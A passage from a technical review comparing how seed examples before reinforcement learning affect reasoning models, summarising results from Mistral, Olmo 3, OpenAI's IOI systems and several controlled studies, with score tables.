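Mistral got its best single-attempt results in mathematics and programming by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone did about as well as imitation in mathematics, which contradicts DeepSeek's experience with a model of similar size. Mistral credits its training system for this result. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek started from a base model, while Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on AIME 2024 before this training.

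The combined version does worst when only the model's most common answer is scored. This would be expected if seeding had made the model's errors more consistent, but the difference between best and worst is only two problems out of 30. Mistral did observe some narrowing directly, as the model's outputs had far lower *entropy*, a measure of how much its choices vary between samples, after imitation. To compensate, Mistral loosened the clipping limit so that rare tokens could become common faster. It also found that a prompt line telling the model to be as casual and as long as it wanted increased entropy and helped exploration. Developers can therefore partly offset the narrowing effect of seeds.

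The comparison doesn't hold total effort constant, because the seeded model learned from solutions by Magistral Medium, a larger model that had been through its own long training. A developer without Magistral Medium would have to do that training first. As with DeepSeek-R1's seeds, the examples came from an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning examples.

In a separate experiment, Mistral trained Mistral Medium 3 to imitate about 1.3 million solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning using its hardest problems. Reinforcement learning still added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench, though the score on GPQA fell from 72.9% to 71.0%. Mistral doesn't compare this with training on the same number of human-written solutions, which would be hard to obtain.

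### Olmo 3 RL-Zero and the data behind a cold start

Outsiders can't check what data the starting models for Ring-Zero and Magistral were trained on. But the Allen Institute for AI published its pretraining data along with its models, and *Olmo 3* includes a set of cold-start runs called RL-Zero. For the mathematics run, the developers assembled about 13,300 problems. They removed any that overlapped with the pretraining or test data, and any that the base model solved in all eight attempts. As Liu and colleagues had found with other models, simple prompts worked much better than templates with special formatting, because the base model had been trained on little text formatted that way.

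The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose steeply over the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Its pass@32 also rose, so after training it could solve some problems within 32 attempts that it couldn't before. The model's starting and final scores were close to those in *DAPO*, which used a 32-billion-parameter model and about ten times as many steps.

The developers then repeated the training with random rewards. With some other models, random rewards have raised test scores, which suggests that training was drawing out memorized answers. Olmo's scores stayed flat or fell, which makes it more likely that the gains in the real run came from learning to solve problems.

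The most informative comparison for cold starts involved two early versions of the base model, trained on different data late in pretraining. One had too little reasoning data. During reinforcement learning, its answers stayed short and it didn't develop habits such as backtracking and checking its answers. The other version's answers grew longer and its reasoning became more complex. Both were cold starts by the usual definition, but only the second developed the behaviour people associate with zero RL. Worked reasoning in pretraining can evidently partly replace seed examples, so a report that a model learned to check itself "from scratch" means little unless the developer also describes the pretraining data.

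### o1-ioi and o3: procedures designed by people

OpenAI tested a different kind of human guidance. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training in programming. It followed a procedure that people had designed for choosing among its attempts:

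1. Split each problem into its scored parts, and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups using a learned score, results on the public tests and other signs of error.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

This system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 with 50 programs chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal, so the model had written much better programs than the procedure selected.

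The later model, o3, scored 396 with only 50 submissions. OpenAI took 1,024 attempts at each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. On the contest site Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, while o1-ioi with its full procedure had reached 2,214. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of its faster solution, so it had learned to do part of what o1-ioi's human-designed procedure did.

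This comparison concerns what a system does with its attempts during a test, so it isn't direct evidence about seed examples. OpenAI attributes o3's checking to reinforcement learning but doesn't specify what o3 may have imitated before that. Besides using a different procedure, o3 had much more training and newer data. OpenAI would have had to run the human-designed procedure with o3 to isolate the value of that design.

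Results from later contests suggest that such procedures still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. With this method, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models trained first to imitate synthetic reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. These models also use a human-designed procedure, repeated refinement, for the 2025 and 2026 contests. A model that learns to check its own work can make a particular human-designed procedure unnecessary, as o3 did, but a stronger model can still benefit from a new one.

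### What developers now use as seeds

DeepSeek has continued to use imitation before reinforcement learning, despite R1-Zero's success without it. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions. Each expert first imitated "high-quality, domain-specific data" and then practised with GRPO. DeepSeek combined the experts by having a single model write its own answers and learn from the probabilities that the experts gave to them. It's unclear from the description of the data whether people or models wrote it, so DeepSeek hasn't necessarily retreated from its argument against human reasoning.

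Models wrote most of the seed examples whose authorship is clear. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, before reinforcement learning. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) describes a system that speeds up programs for graphics chips. GPT-5.4 wrote some of its seed examples, using feedback from running the code. Mistral and Ant Group used their own models' solutions. The number of examples ranges from a few thousand for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.3 million in Mistral's experiment.

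These developers therefore usually choose between another model's reasoning and their own model's, and seldom decide whether to use human solutions at all. Their results can't settle whether human-written examples limit what a model discovers. Imitating another model may still pass on human habits, since that model also learned from human text.

*Olmo 3* suggests that seeding a model with examples from a weaker source can hurt its performance. The developers' main reasoning model, unlike RL-Zero, begins with imitation. When they trained an early version further on answers from Qwen3-32B, its average score fell from 70.3% to 64.5%, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. When they instead paired each of the same answers with a worse one from a much smaller model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two, the average rose to 72.9%. This preference training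 also reduced the variety of the model's outputs while raising pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, so the lower entropy that Mistral saw after seeding does not prove that a model has lost solutions.

### Models that stop using their tools

The case for seeds is often strongest for agents that use tools. The model writes a request, for example to search the web or enlarge part of an image, and a program carries it out and returns the result. Several developers tried to teach tool use by reinforcement learning alone and found that the model stopped using the tools.

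*ImagineAgent* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to identify what people in a picture are doing with the objects around them. The model had tools to crop the image, look up information or generate another view of the scene, but with direct reinforcement learning it called them less and less often. The researchers then had Qwen3-VL-32B write worked examples, used a second model to remove flawed ones, and trained their model on the remaining 6,000 or so before reinforcement learning. *VepAgent* (2026), on predicting events in videos, reports the same decline in almost the same words, so it adds little independent evidence. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), on spotting unusual events in videos, direct training collapsed. The model seldom called its video-cropping tool, and when it did, it couldn't use the frames the tool returned.

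Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tools' images looked too different from the model's pretraining data. The trap that AlphaStar's developers described with aircraft in StarCraft could also help explain the result. A model that uses a tool clumsily may do worse than it would without one, and reinforcement learning then makes it call the tool less often. Seeds can get a model past this point by teaching it to use the tool's results before the reward discourages the calls. However, all three teams describe their unseeded runs as preliminary and may have put little effort into making them work.

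*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) gives scores for a 3-billion-parameter model that uses tools to check its answers about images. On the benchmark CVBench, the model scored 75.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 77.9% with seeds alone and 83.8% with both. Combining the two methods also beat using either alone in most of Mistral's tests.

Other agents learn to use tools without seeds. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the papers on training models to search for information skipped the seed stage. Many of those models had already learned to follow instructions, and the prompt for one well-known system, Search-R1, explains in plain words how to request a search. If a model can already make some useful calls at the start of training, reinforcement learning can reward them. WebSailor, built for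 harder web tasks with many steps, ended up much better with seeds than without. According to Li and colleagues, successes on such tasks are too rare at first for reinforcement learning to make much progress.

The content of the seeds matters as much as whether a developer uses them. *ASTER* (2026) compared several starts for a model that mixes reasoning with tool calls. Without seeds, the model drifted towards using its tools as little as possible. Two existing sets of examples, in which most solutions contained only a few calls, led to no better results than starting without seeds. A set of 45,000 examples with long chains of calls did best, and the model trained on it kept using its tools heavily throughout reinforcement learning.

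Seeds can also prevent a model from learning a skill it could have learned without them. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code to reproduce a chart, looks at the result and corrects its code. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to correct itself through reinforcement learning without seeds. After training on examples with only one attempt per chart, it wrote better code, but the same reinforcement learning no longer taught it to correct itself. Adding examples with several attempts restored this learning. The fully seeded model scored about 1% higher than the unseeded one and described the differences between images in more detail, while the unseeded model's reasoning was short and abstract.

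*VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, found that training on an existing set of reasoning examples before reinforcement learning made the final model worse. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 66.1%, 71.2% and 56.4% on three benchmarks. With the examples first, it scored 61.7%, 64.3% and 53.5%, lower than the 66.0%, 67.1% and 54.7% it had scored before either kind of training. The developers went straight to reinforcement learning because they consider such examples expensive and often noisy, and think a modern model has little need of them to learn the format.

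## Controlled experiments that add a seed stage before reinforcement learning

Several research groups have run smaller experiments than the developers', varying the seed stage and keeping most of the other training the same. In some, seeding limited the model's learning, while in others it greatly helped a model that was learning very little. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the seeds had very different contents and some models needed help that others didn't.

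### Short solutions that held a model back

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also trained one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, to imitate about 15,000 short mathematics solutions for either 100 or 500 steps, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as the untouched base model.

The seeded models started with much higher accuracy. But the unseeded model reached the highest accuracy during reinforcement learning, and the model with 500 seed steps had the lowest peak accuracy. The unseeded model's answers also grew longer.

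Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label useful habits in answers to olympiad problems. In the unseeded run, checking a result and backtracking from a mistake were almost absent at first but rose to about half of the answers. In the run with 100 seed steps, both habits levelled off at lower rates, as did working through a problem case by case. In the run with 500 seed steps, checking and case-by-case work declined markedly late in training. The theory of imitation predicts this effect for habits that the seeds leave out.

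It isn't clear whether this counts as evidence about human-written examples. The solutions came from the parts of NuminaMath, a large public collection, that are based on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People wrote the original solutions in both datasets. Zeng and colleagues say that the seed text didn't come from models that write long reasoning, but they don't specify whether it kept the original wording or a model had revised it. Like the textbook answers that DeepSeek complains about, the seeds are short and leave out the checking.

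The lower ceiling may have another explanation. The practice problems for reinforcement learning also came from MATH, so the seeded model had probably already imitated solutions to many of them. If it then got those problems right every time, it would have learned nothing from them.

A second experiment avoids most of this overlap. Zeng and colleagues seeded the same model with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and mostly model-written answers, using 512 examples per step. They then ran up to 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and recorded the best result:

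| Seed steps | Examples seen, with repeats | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.0% | 70.6% | 16.7% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 93.0% | 69.4% | 10.4% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 10,240 | 92.6% | 65.2% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 102,400 | 90.3% | 59.0% | 2.1% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 88.9% | 48.8% | 2.5% | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 2,048,000 | 87.7% | 52.0% | 2.1% | 34.0% |

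More seeding hurt the model mainly on hard problems. Its score on grade-school problems fell by about 4 points, while its AIME score fell almost to zero. Most of the damage came within the first 1,000 steps, or a little over one pass through the collection. Most of these seeds were model-written, so this kind of loss can occur without human-written text.

The first ten steps may have done almost no harm. The unseeded model's AIME score comes from a single attempt at each problem, while the seeded models' scores must be averages, because one attempt at each of 30 problems can't produce a score of 10.4%. Averaged over 32 attempts, the unseeded model scored 13.1%. With that figure, its overall average would be 49.0%, less than a point above the model with ten seed steps. So about 5,000 examples lowered this model's average very little, and about 10,000 lowered it by 4 or 5 points.

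These runs were short, with about 820,000 sampled answers over a hundred rounds, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. In theory, longer training might be enough for a seeded model to recover what the seeds suppressed. Zeng and colleagues also tested seeding on only one base model, which turned out to be good at learning to check its work without help.

The unseeded run is also evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. Unlike the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested, the trained Mistral Small stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128, on two sets of competition problems. This is possibly because the base model almost never checked its work, leaving more for training to add.

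### Examples of checking that rescued a model

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a case where seeding made reinforcement learning work. They trained two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

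The researchers examined four habits as a possible cause: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. Qwen's score rose as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama developed little of either.

To test whether these habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown games using only the habits they specified. Llama imitated 1,000 of these model-written solutions before reinforcement learning. The researchers also prepared Llama in several other ways for comparison:

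| How they prepared Llama | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No preparation | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that show all four habits | As good as unprepared Qwen, or better |
| Solutions that show the habits but reach wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical web text rewritten to show the habits | About as good as unprepared Qwen |
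| Mathematical web text without the habits | Limited improvement |

The filler result shows that writing longer answers was not enough for Llama. The result for wrong answers is more surprising, but the seeds only had to get Llama to check its attempts and try again after a failure. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts that reached the target. This suggests that a failed attempt with visible checking can be a more useful seed example than a polished solution without it.

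Reinforcement learning also changed how much the model used each habit, depending on which habits the seed data showed. When the seed data showed all four, the trained model did more backtracking and checking and less of the other two. But when the seed data paired backtracking with just one other habit, such as working backward, the model still used that habit after training.

The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether pretraining could supply the habits instead. Gandhi and colleagues used a Qwen model to find web documents that showed the habits and others that didn't, and to rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. For the first group, they explicitly told Qwen to include the habits in its rewrites. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. The test therefore shows that more varied mathematical text can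 prepare a model for Countdown, but not that unedited human writing would. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, checking and backtracking were infrequent.

Seeding with empty reasoning did not help Llama, and it harmed Qwen, which stopped using habits it had shown before. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral Small similarly lost some of its checking after imitating solutions that contained little of it. In both studies, seeds that showed a useful habit helped a model that lacked it, but seeds without the habit suppressed it in a model that could otherwise develop it.

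Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model may need certain habits before reinforcement learning can make good use of longer reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* shows that these habits can be very rare at the start. Mistral Small began with almost no checking or backtracking and learned both without a seed stage. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, checking and case-by-case work became three to four times as common. A larger model may produce a rare habit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

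Countdown also favours checking more than most problems do, because a player can tell at once whether an attempt has reached the target. Since every set of seeds that taught the habits included backtracking, the experiment can't show whether checking alone would have been enough.

### Hard problems and easy ones

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, tested seeding on 50 kinds of problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The easiest ask for the number of points, while the hardest include finding a route that visits every point exactly once. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, so even the "unseeded" versions had already learned to follow instructions. For the seeds, they had a larger Qwen model attempt the problems and kept about 4,500 correct solutions. The model with 7 billion parameters gave these results:

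| Training | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 57.4% | 3.3% |
| Seeds only | 72.6% | 11.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 96.9% | 13.7% |
| Seeds, then reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 23.6% |

On the easiest tasks, the starting model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work well, and seeding didn't help. On the hardest tasks, the model had far fewer correct answers to learn from. The training sampled answers in groups of five per problem. If the model had solved each of the hardest problems 3.3% of the time, only about 15% of the groups would have contained a correct answer. Guo and colleagues saw many groups with no correct answers on tasks such as matching the points of two identically structured graphs. Training on the seeds alone produced a lower score than reinforcement learning alone, but combining them scored about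 10 points higher than reinforcement learning alone.

The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model benefited from seeding at every level of difficulty. Its average rose from 50.1% with reinforcement learning alone to 59.8% with seeding followed by reinforcement learning. The relative improvement was again larger on harder tasks.

Seeding is only one way to get a model to learn from hard problems. The seeded 3-billion-parameter model solved 7.6% of the hardest tasks after practising on the full range of difficulty. A second seeded version, which practised only on the two hardest levels, solved 17.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the choice of problems, but they also raised the number of answers per problem from 5 to 16 and doubled the length limit, so any of these changes could have helped. The second version did much worse on the easiest tasks, solving 69.4% instead of 94.9%.

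The seeds also influenced how the model solved problems. To find the shortest path between two points, the starting model used several methods, including Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard procedure that requires careful bookkeeping and that the model often got wrong. Both trained versions largely stopped using it. The version trained without seeds checked neighbouring points and adjusted its path as it went, which Guo and colleagues compare to human heuristics. The version trained with seeds mostly used breadth-first search, a textbook method that examines all points one step away, then all points two steps away, and so on.

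Difficulty alone doesn't explain every result. *VideoAuto-R1* reports lower final scores on all three benchmarks after seeding with model-written reasoning about videos. The scores had already fallen by 5.9, 3.1 and 0.9 points after the model imitated the examples and before reinforcement learning began, so the drop came from the seeding itself. Reinforcement learning then recovered 1.6 points on the first benchmark and 0.3 on the second, and lost another 0.3 on the third.

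The developers blame low-quality reasoning in the seed examples, which they think distorted the behaviour of an already strong model. The task may also have mattered. When they retested three existing video models, answering directly was at least as accurate as reasoning first on several benchmarks. VideoChat-R1, for example, scored 65.7% on a general video test when it answered directly and 63.9% when it reasoned first. But reasoning first helped all three models on questions about instructional videos, which often involve mathematics or physics. Seed examples that teach a model to explain what it sees may therefore add chances for error without teaching a skill it needs. The developers tried only one set of seed examples, so better ones might have helped.

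### Stronger models gain less from seeds

If seeds mainly help with problems that a model can't yet solve, a stronger model should gain less from them. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this with four Qwen models that answer questions about images. They used about 50,000 model-written solutions as seeds and practised on about 30,000 problems from the same sources. They ran each experiment with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and DAPO:

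| Model | Average before training | Change from adding seeds before GRPO | Change from adding seeds before DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | +4.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | +3.4 points | +1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | +1.0 point | −0.1 points |

With DAPO, the benefit declines steadily as models get stronger, but with GRPO it clearly drops only for the strongest model. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shortage of correct attempts from weaker models.

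The source of the seeds is another possible explanation. Two models wrote them, and one was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the four models in the test. Some of the seeds it trained on were therefore its own outputs, while the weakest model learned from much better solvers. The table can't separate the effect of the learner's strength from the effect of the gap between learner and teacher. *G1* is consistent with this explanation, because Guo and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter model would have gained more from a stronger teacher.

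*Reasoning Curriculum* makes a similar comparison for text models, using seeds from a much stronger teacher. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to 20,000 NuminaMath problems, and the developers kept 10,000 that reached the correct answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on subjects including mathematics, programming and logic. Seeding raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, the stronger model, from 55.1% to 57.7%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41.9% to 47.0%.

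Nearly half of Llama's overall improvement comes from one of the 16 tests, in which the model predicts the output of a short program. Its score on that test rose from 23% to 61%. On four of the other tests, the seeded model scored slightly lower than the unseeded one.

These seeds came from the same collection as the short solutions in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but DeepSeek-R1 had written new, much longer reasoning for the problems. The short solutions lowered the highest performance one model could reach, while the long ones improved two other models. This fits the evidence from Countdown that seeds should show the model how to search for an answer, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes better seeds, because the models and the practice problems also differed.

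### Why Llama failed in one study and learned in another

Some studies report that certain models can't learn through reinforcement learning without a seed stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* while looking for ways to shorten models' reasoning. They trained three base models both by imitation of model-written solutions and by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.3% across five tests with reinforcement learning alone and 34.4% with imitation alone. The other two models did worse with reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9.4%, compared with 14.3% for imitation, and Mistral-7B averaged 8.8%, compared with 11.1%.

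Yet zero RL raised the averages of both models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Mistral-7B from 5.3% to 18.6%. These averages cover different tests, so they can't be set directly against those of Wang and colleagues. But the two studies share three tests, which give this picture for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Study | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
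| None | *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 13.6% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only, harder problems | *Efficient Reasoning* | 12.6% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only, easier problems | *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 23.0% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| Seeds only | *Efficient Reasoning* | 29.8% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Seeds, then reinforcement learning | *Efficient Reasoning* | 28.8% | 9.5% | 10.0% |

The two groups tested their models under different conditions, so small differences in scores mean little. Still, the model with the failed cold start ended with about the same scores as the other study's base model had at the start, while the model with the successful cold start improved on all three tests.

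The choice of practice problems probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used DeepMath-103K, chosen partly for its many difficult problems. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school problems and the easiest level of MATH. When they trained Mistral-7B on harder MATH problems instead, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Wang and colleagues' unseeded Llama also gave long answers, averaging 2,763 tokens, more than four times the length of those from the model trained by imitation.

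Formatting may have been the other obstacle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the base models struggled to follow instructions about how to present an answer. For Llama and Mistral-7B, Zeng and colleagues used a simple prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning, and didn't require a special format. In a separate test, they gave Llama a reward of −1 whenever it failed to put its final answer in a box. The model optimized for the format without learning to solve the problems, and eventually collapsed. *Reasoning Curriculum* avoided this difficulty by starting from Llama's instruction-tuned version, because the base model's unreliable formatting made its answers hard to extract and slowed its learning.

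No one has repeated the failed run with only the problems or only the format changed, and other settings may also have contributed to the failure. Wang and colleagues trained Llama at a fifth of Qwen's learning rate and Mistral-7B at a tenth, so these models may have learned more slowly for that reason alone.

A failed cold start therefore doesn't prove that a model needs worked examples, since easier problems and a simpler prompt may be enough. The successful cold start doesn't show that seeds are unnecessary either, because Llama scored higher on MATH-500 after imitation alone than after the successful zero RL run, and the seeded model also did better on OlympiadBench. Most of the improvement in *SimpleRL-Zoo* came from grade-school problems, on which Llama's score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. Mistral-7B's improvement looks even less like better reasoning, because its longer responses included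 incoherent text in several languages and it didn't develop the habits that the larger Mistral model had learned.

### Experiments that also control pretraining

In all these experiments, the apparent effect of seeding may depend on examples already in the starting model's pretraining data. To avoid this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated their own problems and trained small models on them from scratch.

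The problems were arithmetic stories, such as ones about the number of animals in a zoo. For each problem, a program laid out which quantities depended on which others, then turned this structure into text. This let the researchers choose exactly how many operations a problem needed and put the same calculation into different stories. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

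Reinforcement learning had different effects depending on the length of the problems:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it raised first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. The model became more reliable at what it could already do.
- On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by as much as 42 points, if the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The starting model solved these only occasionally.
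- This practice also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved and which were longer than any it practised on.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the dispute over discovery and sharpening. Researchers find sharpening when they test a model on familiar kinds of problems, but they can find new solutions when they train it on problems just beyond its current ability.

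A second experiment measured how much a model needs to have seen before reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations from one kind of story, and added a small share of two-operation problems from another kind. They then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model didn't learn to solve its longer problems. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The pretraining examples didn't have to show long solutions, but the model needed some experience with the basic steps in that setting. Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-puzzle experiment had suggested the same.

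The closest equivalent to a seed stage in this study is *mid-training*, a period of further imitation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used program-generated solutions with 11 to 14 operations for this stage and divided a fixed computing budget between imitation and reinforcement learning. For problems of the same length as the examples, devoting 80% of the budget to imitation gave the best first-attempt accuracy. For longer problems, the model did better when most of the budget went to reinforcement learning, though combining the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

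This comparison is fairer than most because it counts the computing used by the seed stage, but its setup is unusually favourable to seeds. Every generated solution was correct, and the tests accepted only the reference steps, so the examples couldn't displace a better strategy. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the seeds did harm by suppressing useful habits that the examples didn't show. A model with 100 million parameters that has read only arithmetic stories may also have little in common with one trained on the web, so the 1% threshold may not apply to real pretraining.

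A short seed stage may not make up for basic skills that pretraining didn't supply. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning an entire model failed to add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it ran for about as long as pretraining. When developers save most explicit reasoning examples for later stages, even simple two-step reasoning begins to appear only in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers recommend mixing such examples into pretraining from early on.

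A few examples may be enough to change how a model uses the skills it has, even if teaching it new skills takes something closer to pretraining. This could explain why Llama improved at Countdown after just 1,000 examples. It could already add, subtract, multiply and divide, but it lacked the habit of checking a result and trying again.

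## Experiments comparing human-written with model-written examples

The short solutions that held back Mistral Small in *SimpleRL-Zoo* came from human sources, but human authorship may not have been the cause. Human solutions also tend to be brief, skip steps and use wording to which a model assigns low probability. Researchers have tried to separate these properties by training the same model on different solutions. Most of these experiments end after imitation training, so they show what the model learns from the examples but not how that affects later reinforcement learning.

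### Wrong answers that taught more than correct human solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small base models on the human solutions that come with MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For comparison, they had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each problem 64 times, then built one training set from attempts with right answers and another from attempts with wrong answers. They also had this larger Gemma paraphrase some of the human solutions without adding detail. The table gives the highest test accuracy each model reached:

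| Model and test | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | – | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56% | – | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | – | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | – | 59% | 58% |
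| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 45% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 46% | 45% | 47% |

The models in the table did better after training on wrong answers than after training on correct human solutions, except for Qwen on MATH. Qwen could already solve 53% of the MATH problems and gained little from any of the training sets. Training on human solutions also did little for the other small models on MATH. Gemma-2-2B peaked at 17% and Llama at 19%, the same as their scores before training when the prompt included four worked examples.

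Wrong answers often followed mostly sound reasoning. The researchers read ten solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six of them. Four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

Chandra and colleagues think the models learned more from the synthetic text partly because it was more familiar to them. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.57 on the correct model-written ones. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, so these values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. The results for paraphrased solutions fit this explanation, because paraphrasing closed half of the gap for Gemma-2-2B on MATH. However, it lowered the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, by only 3%. In the published example, the paraphrase also ends with a line in the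 answer format specified in the prompt. The human solution has no such line, so some of the improvement may come from formatting.

Familiar wording alone doesn't make a training example effective. The researchers had the larger Gemma write absurd solutions, such as one that multiplies a ratio of lemons to gallons by a square root. Gemma-2-2B assigned this text about the same likelihood as the sound solutions, but scored 8% on MATH after training only on it. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, which has no human solutions. Three models reached 34–38% after training on right answers, compared with 16–21% after training on wrong ones.

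The peak scores may also exaggerate the advantage of training on model-written solutions with wrong answers. On MATH, Llama peaked at 23% with these solutions and 19% with human-written ones, but its average score was lower with the model-written solutions, at 15% compared with 17%.

### The search that a published solution leaves out

A solution written to convince a reader can leave out most of the search that led to it. Suppose the problem is to find all positive integers n for which n² + 12 is a perfect square.

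| Textbook solution | A search that might have led to it |
|---|---|
| Let n² + 12 = m². Then (m − n)(m + n) = 12. The factors differ by 2n, so both are even or both are odd. They must be 2 and 6, so n = 2. | Small values of n give 13, 16, 21, 28, 37. So n = 2 works, but are there others? Remainders after dividing by 4 rule nothing out. Two squares differ by 12, so try factoring: (m − n)(m + n) = 12. With 1 and 12, m would be 6.5. With 3 and 4, it would be 3.5. With 2 and 6, m = 4 and n = 2. The other pairs fail because one factor is odd and the other even. Check: 4 + 12 = 16. |

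A textbook solution begins with the idea that works. A model trained to imitate it gets practice at stating a good idea, but not at finding one or at dropping a method that leads nowhere. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) also points to "didactic shortcuts", the steps that an expert skips because a human reader can fill them in. A model that reasons by writing may need to write those steps out to get the next one right.

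If missing search were the whole problem, people could fix it by writing down their thinking. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with volunteers who had competed in mathematics. The volunteers solved 50 competition-level problems and recorded their thought processes in detail. The team then revised the solutions three times:

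- Version 2 marked the stages of the search with headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
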